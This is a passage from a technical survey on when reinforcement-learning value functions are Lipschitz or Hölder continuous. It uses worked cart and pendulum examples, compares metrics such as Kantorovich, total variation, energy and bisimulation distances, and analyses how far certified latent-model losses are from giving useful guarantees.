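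The tightened condition can be much too strict. Suppose the cart can move up to 20 cm in either direction, but not past 10 m. Near 10 m, each centimetre forward shortens the longest permitted forward move by a centimetre, so K_A = 1 and the condition becomes 2γ < 1, which fails at γ = 0.99. But a cart that is 1 cm ahead needs to move 1 cm less to reach the same place, so every position one cart can reach is no farther from some position the other can reach than the carts are from each other. Comparing reachable positions directly gives K_V ≤ 100 for the parking reward, the same bound as without the restriction.

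Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) note in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* that when the set of available actions changes abruptly between states, continuous action values do not imply continuous state values. For example, if a cart with a flat battery can unload for a reward of 1 only at 9 m or beyond, its value is 1 at 9 m and 0 a micrometre short of it.

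The same reasoning about sets covers a recent extension. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (June 2026) studies optimal value functions when an adversary may perturb the transition law, which is one way to protect a policy against a wrong model. In a simple version, the adversary picks any next-state distribution within a fixed Kantorovich distance ε of the nominal one. Let P₁ and P₂ be the nominal distributions in two states, a distance δ apart, and let the adversary choose M in the first state. Mixing M with P₂, with weight δ/(ε + δ) on P₂, gives a distribution within ε of P₂ and within δ of M. Each choice in one state therefore has a counterpart within δ in the other, so the worst-case expected value changes by at most K_V δ and the constant K_R/(1 − γK_P) stays the same. If ε varied with the state, the recursion would need another term.

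### Value functions of a given policy

A safety case usually concerns the policy that an engineer means to deploy, which may be far from optimal. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, treat policies that are themselves K_π-Lipschitz. Two states a distance d apart receive actions up to K_π d apart, so their next states can be K_P(1 + K_π)d apart. If γK_P(1 + K_π) is below 1, then

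$$K_Q = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P(1+K_\pi)}, \qquad K_V=(1+K_\pi)\,K_Q$$

These are Hinderer's formulas with the policy's Lipschitz constant in place of the action sets' constant. Pirotta and colleagues build on the result to choose step sizes in training. They bound how fast a policy's expected return changes with its parameters, then choose updates that guarantee an improvement. Smaller Lipschitz constants allow larger steps.

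For the cart policy a = 0.1(9 − x), the theorem gives no bound at γ = 0.99, because 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, which exceeds 1. But the policy sends position x to 0.9x + 0.9, which brings any two carts closer together. With the policy built into the dynamics, the constant is 0.9 and K_V is 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2. The theorem adds the sizes of the changes in state and action, ignoring their signs, whereas a good controller works by making the two changes partly cancel. Gelada and colleagues avoid the problem by stating their condition for the dynamics with the policy included. Rachelson and Lagoudakis acknowledge that a Q-function may be Lipschitz even if their condition fails, and expect a direct estimate of its Lipschitz constant to be better in practice.

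"On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making" proposes using the value function's Lipschitz constant, K_Q, to save computation. If the best action in a state beats the runner-up by Δ, it stays the best within a radius of Δ/(2K_Q), because each action's value changes by at most K_Q per unit of distance. With K_Q = 100 and Δ = 1, the radius is 0.005. The paper tests the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and covers the state space with 8,000 such balls per policy. All five learned policies kept the pole up indefinitely from random starts near upright. However, the experiment used one deliberately pessimistic constant throughout instead of deriving the radii from the theorem.

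### Separation against discounting

When γK_P is below 1, nearby trajectories may separate, but only more slowly than discounting reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9 the dynamics may expand distances by up to 11% a step. The limit is about 1% at γ = 0.99, where a gap would take 70 steps to double, and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. Raising γ so that the agent plans further ahead therefore makes the condition harder to meet. Shortening the time step doesn't help if the discount per second stays the same, because the expansion factor and discount factor per step both move closer to 1.

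In Rachelson and Lagoudakis's pendulum, the angular acceleration near the upright position with no push is about 17.3 times the angle, so small deviations grow by a factor of about 1.5 in each control interval of 0.1 seconds. The condition then holds only for γ below 0.66. At that discount, a reward one second away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to keep the pole up. An ordinary unstable machine can therefore fail the condition even if its motion has no jumps, and collisions can expand distances far more in a single step.

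### Beyond the threshold

When the condition fails, the value function may still be continuous. Harder and Peitz (2024) work out how continuous it is in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*. They build the policy into the dynamics and assume that two runs started a distance d apart are, on average, at most L^t d apart after t steps, so L plays the role of K_P. They also assume that no two states are more than D apart.

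This second assumption is what makes progress possible. For L above 1, the limit L^t d reaches D after ln(D/d)/ln L steps, and from then on the distance between the runs can't exceed D. So their bound uses L^t d up to that moment and D afterwards. The later rewards carry a share of the total weight equal to γ raised to the number of steps before the crossing, which simplifies to

$$\gamma^{\ln(D/d)/\ln L} = \left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}$$

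For a K_R-Lipschitz reward and L > 1/γ, adding both parts gives

$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)| \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\ln L}{\ln(\gamma L)}\,D^{1-\beta}d^{\,\beta}-\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln(\gamma L)}\,d\right]$$

Harder and Peitz distinguish three regimes:

- If L < 1/γ, the value function is Lipschitz with constant K_R/(1 − γL), as before.
- If L = 1/γ, the bound is K_R d(ln(D/d) + 1)/(1 − γ). The value function is Hölder continuous for every exponent below 1, but the constant grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1.
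- If L > 1/γ, the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent β.

In the borderline case, with D = 1 and states a millionth apart, the logarithm contributes a factor of only about 15. The last regime can be much worse. For L = 1.5, roughly the pendulum's rate, and γ = 0.99, the exponent is 0.01005/0.4055, or about 0.0248. Shrinking the distance between two states a millionfold multiplies the leading term by 10^(−6 × 0.0248) = 0.71, a 29% reduction. Halving the term requires shrinking the distance more than a trillionfold. This is because a gap of one millionth, growing by half each step, spans the whole state space after 34 steps, and 71% of the total discount weight falls on later steps.

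Such figures might just mean that the bound is loose, so Harder and Peitz tested it on a system with a very steep value function. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, each step replaces x by x^L, and the reward is x. A run that starts at exactly 1 stays there forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step. A run that starts anywhere below 1 drifts away, slowly at first, and ends up near 0. No step expands distances by more than L. For L = 1.5, comparing the starting points 1 and 0.999999 gives:

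| γ | Exponent | Bound on the difference in value | Actual difference | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (Lipschitz) | 0.000004 | 0.000004 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, two states a millionth of the state space apart have values of 100 and about 28, and the bound is within 2% of the true difference. Harder and Peitz's plots show that the bound is similarly close over a range of distances. They also prove that it is exact in continuous time. For every D, every L above 1 and every γ, the system that multiplies its state by L per unit of time until it reaches D, with a linear reward, attains the bound at every distance. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing more about the system than these constants.

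One such piece of knowledge is where the value function is steep. In the x^L example at γ = 0.99, its slope is infinite only at x = 1. The slope is about 23 at x = 0.9 and smaller below that, so if the system stays below 0.9, the value function is Lipschitz there with a moderate constant.

### A value function that is rough everywhere

For some systems, the value function isn't Lipschitz on any interval, even though the dynamics and reward are smooth. Harder and Peitz cite a 1983 result of Yamaguti and Hata about the logistic map, which replaces x by 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. With the reward x and any γ from 1/2 up to 1, the value function has no derivative at any point. A function that is Lipschitz on some interval has a derivative at almost every point of it, so this value function isn't Lipschitz on any interval.

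A change of variable shows where the roughness comes from. Write x = sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2θ), so each step of the map simply doubles the angle, and the value function becomes

$$V = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\sin^2(2^n\theta) = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}-\frac12\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\cos(2^{n+1}\theta)$$

The last sum is a Weierstrass function, the classic example of a function that is continuous but nowhere differentiable. Each further step adds a wave with γ times the height and twice the frequency of the previous one, so it is 2γ times as steep. When γ ≥ 1/2, successive waves do not get less steep.

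The map's Lipschitz constant is 4, which it attains at both ends of the interval, so the general condition requires γ < 1/4. When γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the value function is infinitely steep at x = 0 and x = 1 and well behaved in between. For this map, the condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the value function to be Lipschitz on the whole interval. At γ = 0.99 the Hölder exponent is ln(1/0.99)/ln 4, or about 0.007, so improving a model of such a system barely lowers a bound with that exponent.

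### Discontinuous dynamics with a constant value

In other systems the value function is smooth even though the condition fails. Grover and colleagues give an example in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the task is to reach 1. The system jumps to 1 if the state is below the chosen action, jumps to 0 if the state is above it, and stays put if the two are equal. Under the action 0.5, the states 0.499 and 0.501 go to opposite ends of the interval, as do any two states on opposite sides of 0.5, however close they are, so no finite K_P exists.

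The action 1, however, takes every state straight to the target. The best achievable probability of success is therefore 1 everywhere, so the optimal value function is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. The discontinuity does not affect this function because the optimal policy never chooses an action that exposes it. A policy that always plays 0.5 succeeds from every state except 0.5, where it waits forever, so its value drops from 1 to 0 at that point. The same environment can thus have a Lipschitz optimal value function and a discontinuous value function for a particular policy. A guarantee about the deployed policy depends on that policy's own value function.

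The example also works only without discounting. If a success at step t counted as γ^t, the optimal value would be 1 at the target and γ everywhere else, a small jump.

For their own algorithm, Grover and colleagues directly assume that the value function is Lipschitz with a known constant. This assumption is weaker than the usual one about transitions, but someone else must find the constant.

### Episodes and noise

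If every run ends after a fixed number of steps T, the sum behind K_V has only T terms:

$$K_V \le K_R\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma K_P)^t$$

This is finite for any K_P. Gelada and colleagues therefore remark that their condition is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time, and the finite-horizon recursion of Rachelson and Lagoudakis leads to the same conclusion. How much this helps depends on K_P and the episode length. With γ = 0.99, K_R = 1 and K_P = 1.02, which is just past the threshold, episodes of 200 steps give a constant of about 620. With K_P = 1.5, episodes of only 50 steps give about 800 million.

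The argument also holds only if both runs end at the same time. If an episode ends when the cart crosses a line, two carts that are very close together can stop at different times, and their values then differ by whatever reward the longer run collects after the shorter one ends.

Random disturbances help more reliably. Harder and Peitz add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the state before every step and prove that the value function w of the disturbed system is differentiable, for any dynamics Φ and any bounded, differentiable reward r. They also give its slope:

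$$\nabla w(x)=\nabla r(x)+\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\Phi(x+\xi))\cdot\xi\big]$$

where ξ is the noise. The formula contains no derivative of Φ, so it doesn't matter how violently the dynamics separate nearby states. The noise blurs the starting point, and two starting points much closer together than σ lead to nearly the same distribution of outcomes.

The formula also yields a Lipschitz constant. For a state on a line, with rewards between 0 and 1 that have a slope of at most 1, the slope of w is at most

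$$1+\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac1\sigma$$

At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01 this is about 3,950, so states a millionth apart differ in value by at most 0.004. The deterministic bound for L = 1.5 was 72.8.

But w is the value function of the noisy system, so the improvement applies to the real system only if that system is noisy too. In the x^L example, a run that starts at exactly 1 would stay there forever without noise. With σ = 0.01, disturbances soon push it away from 1, and its value falls well below 100. If an engineer adds noise only in the simulator, the smooth value function doesn't describe the real machine. The bound on the slope also grows in proportion to 1/σ, so it helps little for a machine with very precise actuators. At σ = 0.00001, the bound is about 4 million.

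## What changes when the distance between states is measured differently

A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of distances, so the constants in the previous sections depend on how we measure the distance between two states. For the cart, metres were the obvious choice. A function with no finite constant under one metric may have a small one under another, and the value-difference bound holds for any metric under which the latent value function is Lipschitz. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021), which concerns how well learning algorithms do on new data, points out that a function can be Lipschitz under several metrics and that the choice can determine how tight a bound is.

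A better metric can sometimes make a bound useful, but more often it moves the difficulty from the Lipschitz constant to the transition loss or to the metric itself.

### Rescaling

If we measure the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres, the model's bias becomes 1 instead of 0.01, and the transition loss L_P grows 100-fold. The parking reward falls by 0.01 per centimetre, so K_R is 0.01. K_P stays at 1 because it is a ratio of two distances in the same space. K_V therefore falls from 100 to 1 along with K_R. The bound depends only on the product K_V L_P, which is 1 in both cases.

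Convention fixes the units of a physical position, but the encoder sets the scale of a latent space during training. If the encoder halves all latent distances and the latent model is rescaled to match, the transition loss halves and K_V doubles. A falling transition loss may therefore only mean that the latent space is shrinking, and a loss published without its K_V gives no information about the guarantee. For this reason, training methods have to limit the latent model's Lipschitz constants while they reduce the loss.

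Rescaling some state variables more than others can lower K_P enough to satisfy γK_P < 1. One example is a system with position x and velocity v, where each step replaces x by 0.9x + v and v by 0.9v. The system always settles at zero. If the distance between two states is the difference in x plus the difference in v, a velocity difference of 1 becomes a position difference of 1 and a velocity difference of 0.9, so K_P is 1.9 and the condition fails for any γ above 0.53. If velocity differences are instead weighted by 20, the same difference counts as 20 before the step and 1 + 18 = 19 after it, so K_P is 0.95. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −|x|, K_V is then about 17. However, the transition loss also weights the model's velocity errors by 20.

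Changing the metric worked because the system is stable, which was not apparent under the first metric. The upright pendulum from the previous section is unstable. Its deviations grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so no weighting of angle against angular velocity brings K_P below that factor.

Replacing the distance d with d^β, for some β between 0 and 1, can still make the condition hold. If the dynamics expand d by a factor of at most L, they expand d^β by at most L^β. With L = 1.5 and β = 0.02, K_P drops to about 1.008, which is just small enough at γ = 0.99. But as β approaches 0, the distance between any two different states approaches 1. At β = 0.02, with distances in metres, a model error of 1 cm counts as 0.91 and an error of one micrometre counts as 0.76. This is the Hölder result of Harder and Peitz in another notation, since a function that is Lipschitz under d^β is Hölder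 continuous under d with exponent β.

### Total variation

At that limit the metric is discrete, so any two different states are at distance 1. The Kantorovich distance then measures only how much probability mass has to move, not how far. It therefore equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Under the discrete metric, the Lipschitz constant of a function is its largest value minus its smallest. Every bounded function is therefore Lipschitz, including the yes-or-no function at the cliff edge, whose constant is 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the dynamics are always Lipschitz too, with K_P at most 1 and γK_P below 1 for every γ below 1. Gelada and colleagues count needing only bounded rewards as an advantage of total variation. However, they use the function's largest absolute value as its Lipschitz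 constant, which can be too small by a factor of two. If a function is 1 at one point and −1 at another, its values differ by 2, while the total variation distance between the points is 1.

The drawback appears in the transition loss. The cart and its model are both deterministic, so each predicts a single next point. A prediction 1 cm from the truth counts as a different point, so the loss is 1 everywhere, the same as if the model were wrong by a kilometre. For a probability at γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 99, although a probability can be off by at most 1.

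Noise lowers the bound. Suppose every move, in reality and in the model, ends with a Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The two distributions are still 1 cm apart but now overlap almost entirely, so the total variation distance is 0.04 and the bound is about 4. With a scatter of 1 m, the total variation distance is 0.004 and the bound is 0.4. In this example, the noise has to be about 80 times as large as the model's error for the bound to fall to one half.

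The metric that best tracks errors in value depends on the task. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random processes, each with a random model, and compared the model's error under three metrics with the resulting error in value. The Kantorovich error correlated strongly with the value error when each state's reward was its index, so that nearby states had similar values. Nearby positions around a parking spot also have similar values, but positions on either side of a cliff edge don't.

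### The energy distance

Gelada and colleagues also consider the energy distance. It is twice the average distance between a draw from P and a draw from Q, minus the average distance between two draws from P and the average distance between two draws from Q:

$$E(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|x-y| - \mathbb{E}\,|x-x'| - \mathbb{E}\,|y-y'|$$

They motivate the energy distance with a sketch of the game Pong. Two frames differ only in the position of the player's paddle, and a curve (drawn for illustration, not computed from the game) shows the optimal value at each paddle position. The value changes steeply in a narrow band and little elsewhere. The band has some width because the controls in the sketch are noisy. With deterministic controls, the curve would be a step. Total variation depends on the height of this curve, and the Kantorovich distance depends on its steepest slope. They argue that the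 energy distance depends on the total change along the curve, so a short steep stretch does little harm.

The idea is sound but the stated norm is wrong. Two points a distance h apart have an energy distance of 2h. If the value function climbs by 1 between them, its total change is 1, so a product of the two would allow a difference of only 2h, or 0.02 for points 1 cm apart. The actual difference is 1. For states on a line, integration by parts gives an inequality that does hold:

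$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\Big| \le \sqrt{\int f'(x)^2\,dx}\;\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac12 E(P,Q)}$$

The slope now enters squared. A climb from 0 to 1 over 10 cm has a steepest slope of 10 per metre, while the first square root is only 3.2. For a true jump it is infinite. (The total change of f does give a valid bound when it multiplies the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. But that gap is 1 for any two different points, which is the weakness of total variation again.)

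The table compares the three bounds for a single step. The value function rises from 0 to 1, either over 10 cm or in a jump, and the model's prediction is off by 1 cm. The next position is either a single point or spread evenly over a metre.

| Value function | Next position | Kantorovich | Energy | Total variation | Largest true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb over 10 cm | Exact | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.1 |
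| Climb over 10 cm | Spread over 1 m | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jump | Exact | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| Jump | Spread over 1 m | none | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All of these bounds are valid, so one can compute each and keep the smallest. The energy distance is never the best of the three here, nor the worst in the rows where it applies. Estimating the Kantorovich distance from samples gives biased gradients, which is another reason to consider alternatives.

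Gelada and colleagues show that their value-difference bounds hold for this whole family of distances. With the Kantorovich distance, two real states with close encodings are also guaranteed to have similar values, up to an error that depends on the losses. This second guarantee fails for total variation, because under the discrete metric no two different latent states are close.

### Distances that measure behaviour

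Another option is to let the task define the distance. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. In the game Asteroids, an example from Gelada and colleagues, the colours of the asteroids vary at random and don't affect play, so two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values. But bisimilarity has no degrees, so two states that differ slightly in one reward are treated the same as two that differ greatly.

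Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004, grade the difference. The distance d is the solution of

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s_1,a),P(\cdot|s_2,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where W_d is the Kantorovich distance computed with d itself. The definition is circular, but starting from d = 0 and applying the right side again and again converges to the only solution. Strictly speaking d is a pseudometric, because different states can be at distance 0. Duality then gives

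$$|V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_2)| \le \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{1-\gamma}$$

so the optimal value function is Lipschitz by construction, with no condition on how fast the dynamics separate states.

A version for a fixed policy uses that policy's rewards and transitions instead of the maximum over actions. For the cart standing still with the parking reward, the equation reduces to d = (1 − γ) × (difference in reward) + γd, so d is the difference in reward. The distance between 8.5 m and 9.5 m is 0, and the distance between 8 m and 9 m is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values at 8 m and 9 m differ by 100, the most the inequality allows.

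For safety, one can drop the rewards and set the distance to 1 whenever one state is labelled "safe" and the other "unsafe". The discounted probability of meeting a specification is then 1-Lipschitz. For the stationary cart, all safe positions are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from every position past the edge, so a 1 cm model error counts as no error at 5 m and as a complete failure at 9.995 m. The jump at the edge is now part of the distance, and computing that distance for a moving cart requires knowing from which states the policy eventually goes over the edge, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. Some metrics for colliding bodies use a related method and treat the states just before and just after an impact as neighbours.

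The computation is also heavy. Each round of the iteration solves a transport problem for every pair of states, and 8,192 states already make about 33.5 million pairs. It requires the real transition probabilities as well, which nobody has. Gelada and colleagues get around this by bounding the distance from the latent model:

$$d(s_1,s_2)\le \frac{(1-\gamma)K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\bar d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+2\Big(L_R+\gamma L_P\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\Big)$$

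where d̄ is the distance between latent states. The latent model's Lipschitz constants are back, and so is the condition that γK_P be below 1.

Recent methods learn an approximation instead. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual method, which adjusts the encoder until the distance between two encoded states matches their bisimulation distance. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) revises the metric and proves that the exact solution still bounds value differences. *BiPACE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, starts from MICo, a distance that can be estimated from samples and also bounds value differences, but its algorithm replaces MICo with a proxy from the policy's hidden representation. According to a theorem in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational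 Bisimulation* (2026), a learned encoder groups observation histories into a true bisimulation if training reaches the global optimum and the networks can represent an exact solution. All of these theorems concern an exact metric or a perfectly trained encoder. A transfer bound would also need a limit on how far the trained version is from the exact one, and that limit is about as hard to obtain as the bound on the model.

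### Finite latent spaces

A model checker needs a latent model with finitely many states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, encode each state as a string of bits and use the discrete metric on these strings. Training needs gradients, so it uses a continuous relaxation of the bits, controlled by a temperature parameter. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023), which deals with partially observable environments, explains that as the temperature goes to zero, the latent metric becomes the discrete metric and K_V becomes a bound on the size of the latent values.

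All the constants are now trivial. K_P is at most 1, and exactly 1 as soon as two latent states have no possible successor in common. K_R is at most the spread of the rewards, and K_V at most that spread divided by 1 − γ. For probabilities it gets simpler still. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the encoder never merges states with different labels, which they ensure by reserving some of the bits for the label. They then prove, for the discounted probability of reaching a target (while staying inside a permitted region, if required),

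$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\Big|Q^{\varphi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\varphi}(\phi(s),a)\Big| \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where φ in the superscript stands for the specification, and both the average on the left and the transition loss are over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The proof uses the same recursion as before. There is no reward error, because the labels match, and the conversion factor is 1, because a probability lies between 0 and 1. The bound contains no Lipschitz constant at all, and the cliff edge causes no trouble. Everything depends on L_P, which is now a total variation distance.

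### The certified losses

Delgrange and colleagues reported such losses for their Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs in 2023, on five standard control benchmarks at γ = 0.99. The last column gives the discounted probability, computed by the model checker in the latent model, that the agent fails before the episode ends, for example by tipping the pole too far in CartPole or not reaching the goal in MountainCar.

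| Benchmark | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound, 99 × loss | Failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |

The bounds range from 13 to 64, but the quantity they limit can't exceed 1. For MountainCar, the latent model gives a failure probability of zero, but the bound allows the actual failure probability to be anything from 0 to 1.

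At γ = 0.99, the bound rules something out only if the loss is below about 0.01. Limiting the average error in probability to 0.05 requires a loss of about 0.0005, which means the latent model can misplace at most 1/2,000 of its probability mass per step. For LunarLander, the loss would have to fall by a factor of 260. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the multiplier to 9, but the LunarLander bound is still 1.2, too high to rule anything out. A guarantee for the initial state, rather than an average over visited states, also multiplies the bound by the average episode length. With 200-step episodes and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 then requires a loss of about 0.0000025.

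Losses that small are hard even to measure. In their 2021 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues estimate the losses to within 0.01, which takes about 33,000 steps by their formula. At γ = 0.99, this tolerance alone adds 0.99 to the bound. Cutting that to 0.025 would take about 53 million steps.

The loss estimator averages 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next. It overstates the loss if the real environment is random, but it is exact apart from sampling error for CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, which move deterministically between resets.

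Merging states is the more important cause, as the cart shows. Suppose the encoder rounds the cart's position to cells 1 m wide and the cart moves 20 cm per step. The cart stays in its cell from 80% of positions and crosses into the next cell from the other 20%. The latent state doesn't record where in the cell the cart is, so the natural latent model predicts an 80% chance of staying and a 20% chance of crossing. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A model in which the cart always stays put has a lower loss, 0.2, even though the cart never reaches the cliff in that model. Smaller cells don't reliably reduce the loss. With 30 cm cells, the cart crosses two times out of three, and the natural model's loss rises to 0.44.

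The latent models nevertheless predicted returns much more accurately than the bound could certify. Delgrange and colleagues compared the discounted return from the start in the real environment and in the latent model. The gaps ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum, while rewards between −½ and ½ would allow a gap of up to 100.

However, a model with a vacuous bound can still make bad predictions. In 2024 work on hierarchical controllers, Delgrange and colleagues trained latent models for rooms in which an agent has to dodge moving adversaries, and the certified losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. On a map of nine rooms where the agent could survive two hits, the latent model gave a discounted success probability of 0.43, while the estimate from 30 runs in the real environment was 0.01.

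## Which parts of a latent model have to be Lipschitz

With a finite latent space and the discrete metric, every Lipschitz constant in a value-difference bound has a simple upper limit. In a continuous latent space, the constants depend on neural networks and have to be kept small. The relevant parts are the latent rewards, transitions and policy, the encoder and, in some systems, a critic. The critic is a network that estimates the transition loss during training, and its estimate is meaningful only if the critic is 1-Lipschitz. The value-difference bound does not require the encoder to be Lipschitz, but other guarantees depend on the encoder's constant.

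### Rewards, transitions and the policy

The bound contains K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P), so K_R has to be finite and K_P has to be below 1/γ. A network made of linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) always has a finite Lipschitz constant. In practice, however, K_R may be too large for the bound to be useful, and K_P may exceed 1/γ. A continuous function on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded interval, is not always Lipschitz, contrary to a remark in *Deep SPI*. For example, √x is continuous on [0, 1], but its slope grows without limit near 0.

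Lipschitz constants for each fixed action are enough for the latent model's optimal policy, and Gelada and colleagues prove that they are also enough for policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in every state. For any other policy, the constants also have to account for how the policy's action probabilities change with the state.

Limiting the slopes of the reward and transition networks doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the latent transitions are 1-Lipschitz for each action, and two actions taken in the same state lead to latent states at most 0.2 apart. Suppose also that the policy shifts at most a share K_π of its probability between actions per unit of latent distance. With the policy included, the constant can be as large as 1 + 0.2K_π. At γ = 0.99 it has to stay below 1.0101, so K_π must be below about 0.05, which means the policy can switch completely from one action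 to another only over a latent distance of about 20 or more. A stabilizing policy may do much better, as the parking cart did, but we can't tell whether it does from the slopes of the two networks.

### Why the encoder can jump

The derivation of the value-difference bound compares each real state with its own encoding, not with another real state, and applies duality only to the latent value function. The encoder affects the bound through the two losses, so it may be discontinuous as long as the losses are small.

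Suppose the cart stands still and receives a reward of −1 per step if it is past the edge at 10 m, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the real value drops from 0 to −100 at the edge. Let the encoder be φ(x) = x up to the edge and x + 1 beyond it, which leaves an empty gap of 1 m in the latent space. Because of this gap, the latent reward can fall gradually from 0 to −1, so K_R = 1. The latent cart stays where it is, so K_P = 1. Both losses are zero, and the bound correctly gives zero difference between the real and latent values.

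This is harder if the cart moves. With steps of 20 cm, carts at 9.79 m and 9.81 m are 2 cm apart in the latent space, but their next encodings are 9.99 and 11.01, so the latent transitions have a Lipschitz constant of at least 51. To lower the constant, the encoder would need another gap of about 1 m at 9.8 m, then one at 9.6 m, and so on. It would then be grouping positions by the number of steps left before the fall, which the model was supposed to predict.

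A limit on the latent reward also forces the encoder to keep some states apart. By the triangle inequality,

$$|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)| \le K_R\,d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+2L_R$$

so if K_R = 1 and the reward loss is small, two states whose rewards differ by 1 need encodings about 1 apart, however close the states are. Training with this limit can't make the transition loss small just by shrinking the latent space, but it may make the encoder steep.

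### When the encoder's constant matters

An engineer may also want to know whether similar real states have similar values. Gelada and colleagues prove that for any two real states and any action,

$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)| \le K_V\,d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+2\,\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the difference between the two latent values, and the second allows for a model error in each state. If both losses are zero, the encoder can't map two states with different values to the same latent state.

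The distance on the right is between encodings. Replacing it with the distance between states requires an encoder with a finite Lipschitz constant K_φ, and the first term then becomes K_V K_φ d(s₁, s₂). The loss term doesn't shrink as the states get closer. For the parked cart with the biased model, two positions 1 cm apart have real values that differ by at most 1, while the theorem's bound on the difference is 1 + 198. The bound would still hold if the real value function had a jump of almost 200.

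With average losses, the version by Gelada and colleagues divides the loss term by the share of time that the policy spends in each of the two states, which is usually zero in a continuous space. *Deep SPI* avoids the division by making a statement about probability. States that the old policy visits satisfy the inequality, with ε in place of the loss term, except with probability at most

$$\delta = \frac{4\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)}{\varepsilon\,(1/D-\gamma)}$$

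where D is again the importance ratio between the new and old policies. For the cart with D = 1, δ is 396/ε. Getting δ down to 5% requires ε = 7,920, although with rewards between −10 and 0 no two values differ by more than 1,000.

Sensor noise also reaches the guarantee through K_φ. Suppose each sensor reading is at most η away from the true state. The agent encodes the reading, so the latent state shifts by up to K_φη. The latent transitions can stretch that shift by a factor of K_P, and noise in the next reading adds another K_φη. The bound for the noisy system therefore uses

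$$L_R+K_RK_\phi\,\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_P+(1+K_P)K_\phi\,\eta$$

in place of the original losses. For the cart with φ(x) = x, an error of 1 mm in the position sensor adds about 20 to the bound of 99. If K_φ were 10 and the latent constants stayed the same, it would add about 200. Rescaling the latent space changes K_φ and K_V by opposite factors, so only their product matters. If training holds K_V at a fixed level, a steep encoder makes the system more sensitive to noise, and neither loss on clean data reveals this.

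### Encoders that round to bits

The encoder in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* computes a number z for each bit of its output and sets the bit to 1 if z is positive and to 0 otherwise. For training, a continuous relaxation replaces this step with an S-shaped curve, σ(2z/λ), where λ is the temperature. The steepest slope of this curve is 1/(2λ), which is 5 at λ = 0.1 and 50 at λ = 0.01, and grows without bound as λ goes to zero. The deployed policy and the model checker both use the zero-temperature limit. The encoder that the guarantee covers is therefore discontinuous by design, even though the one used in training is smooth.

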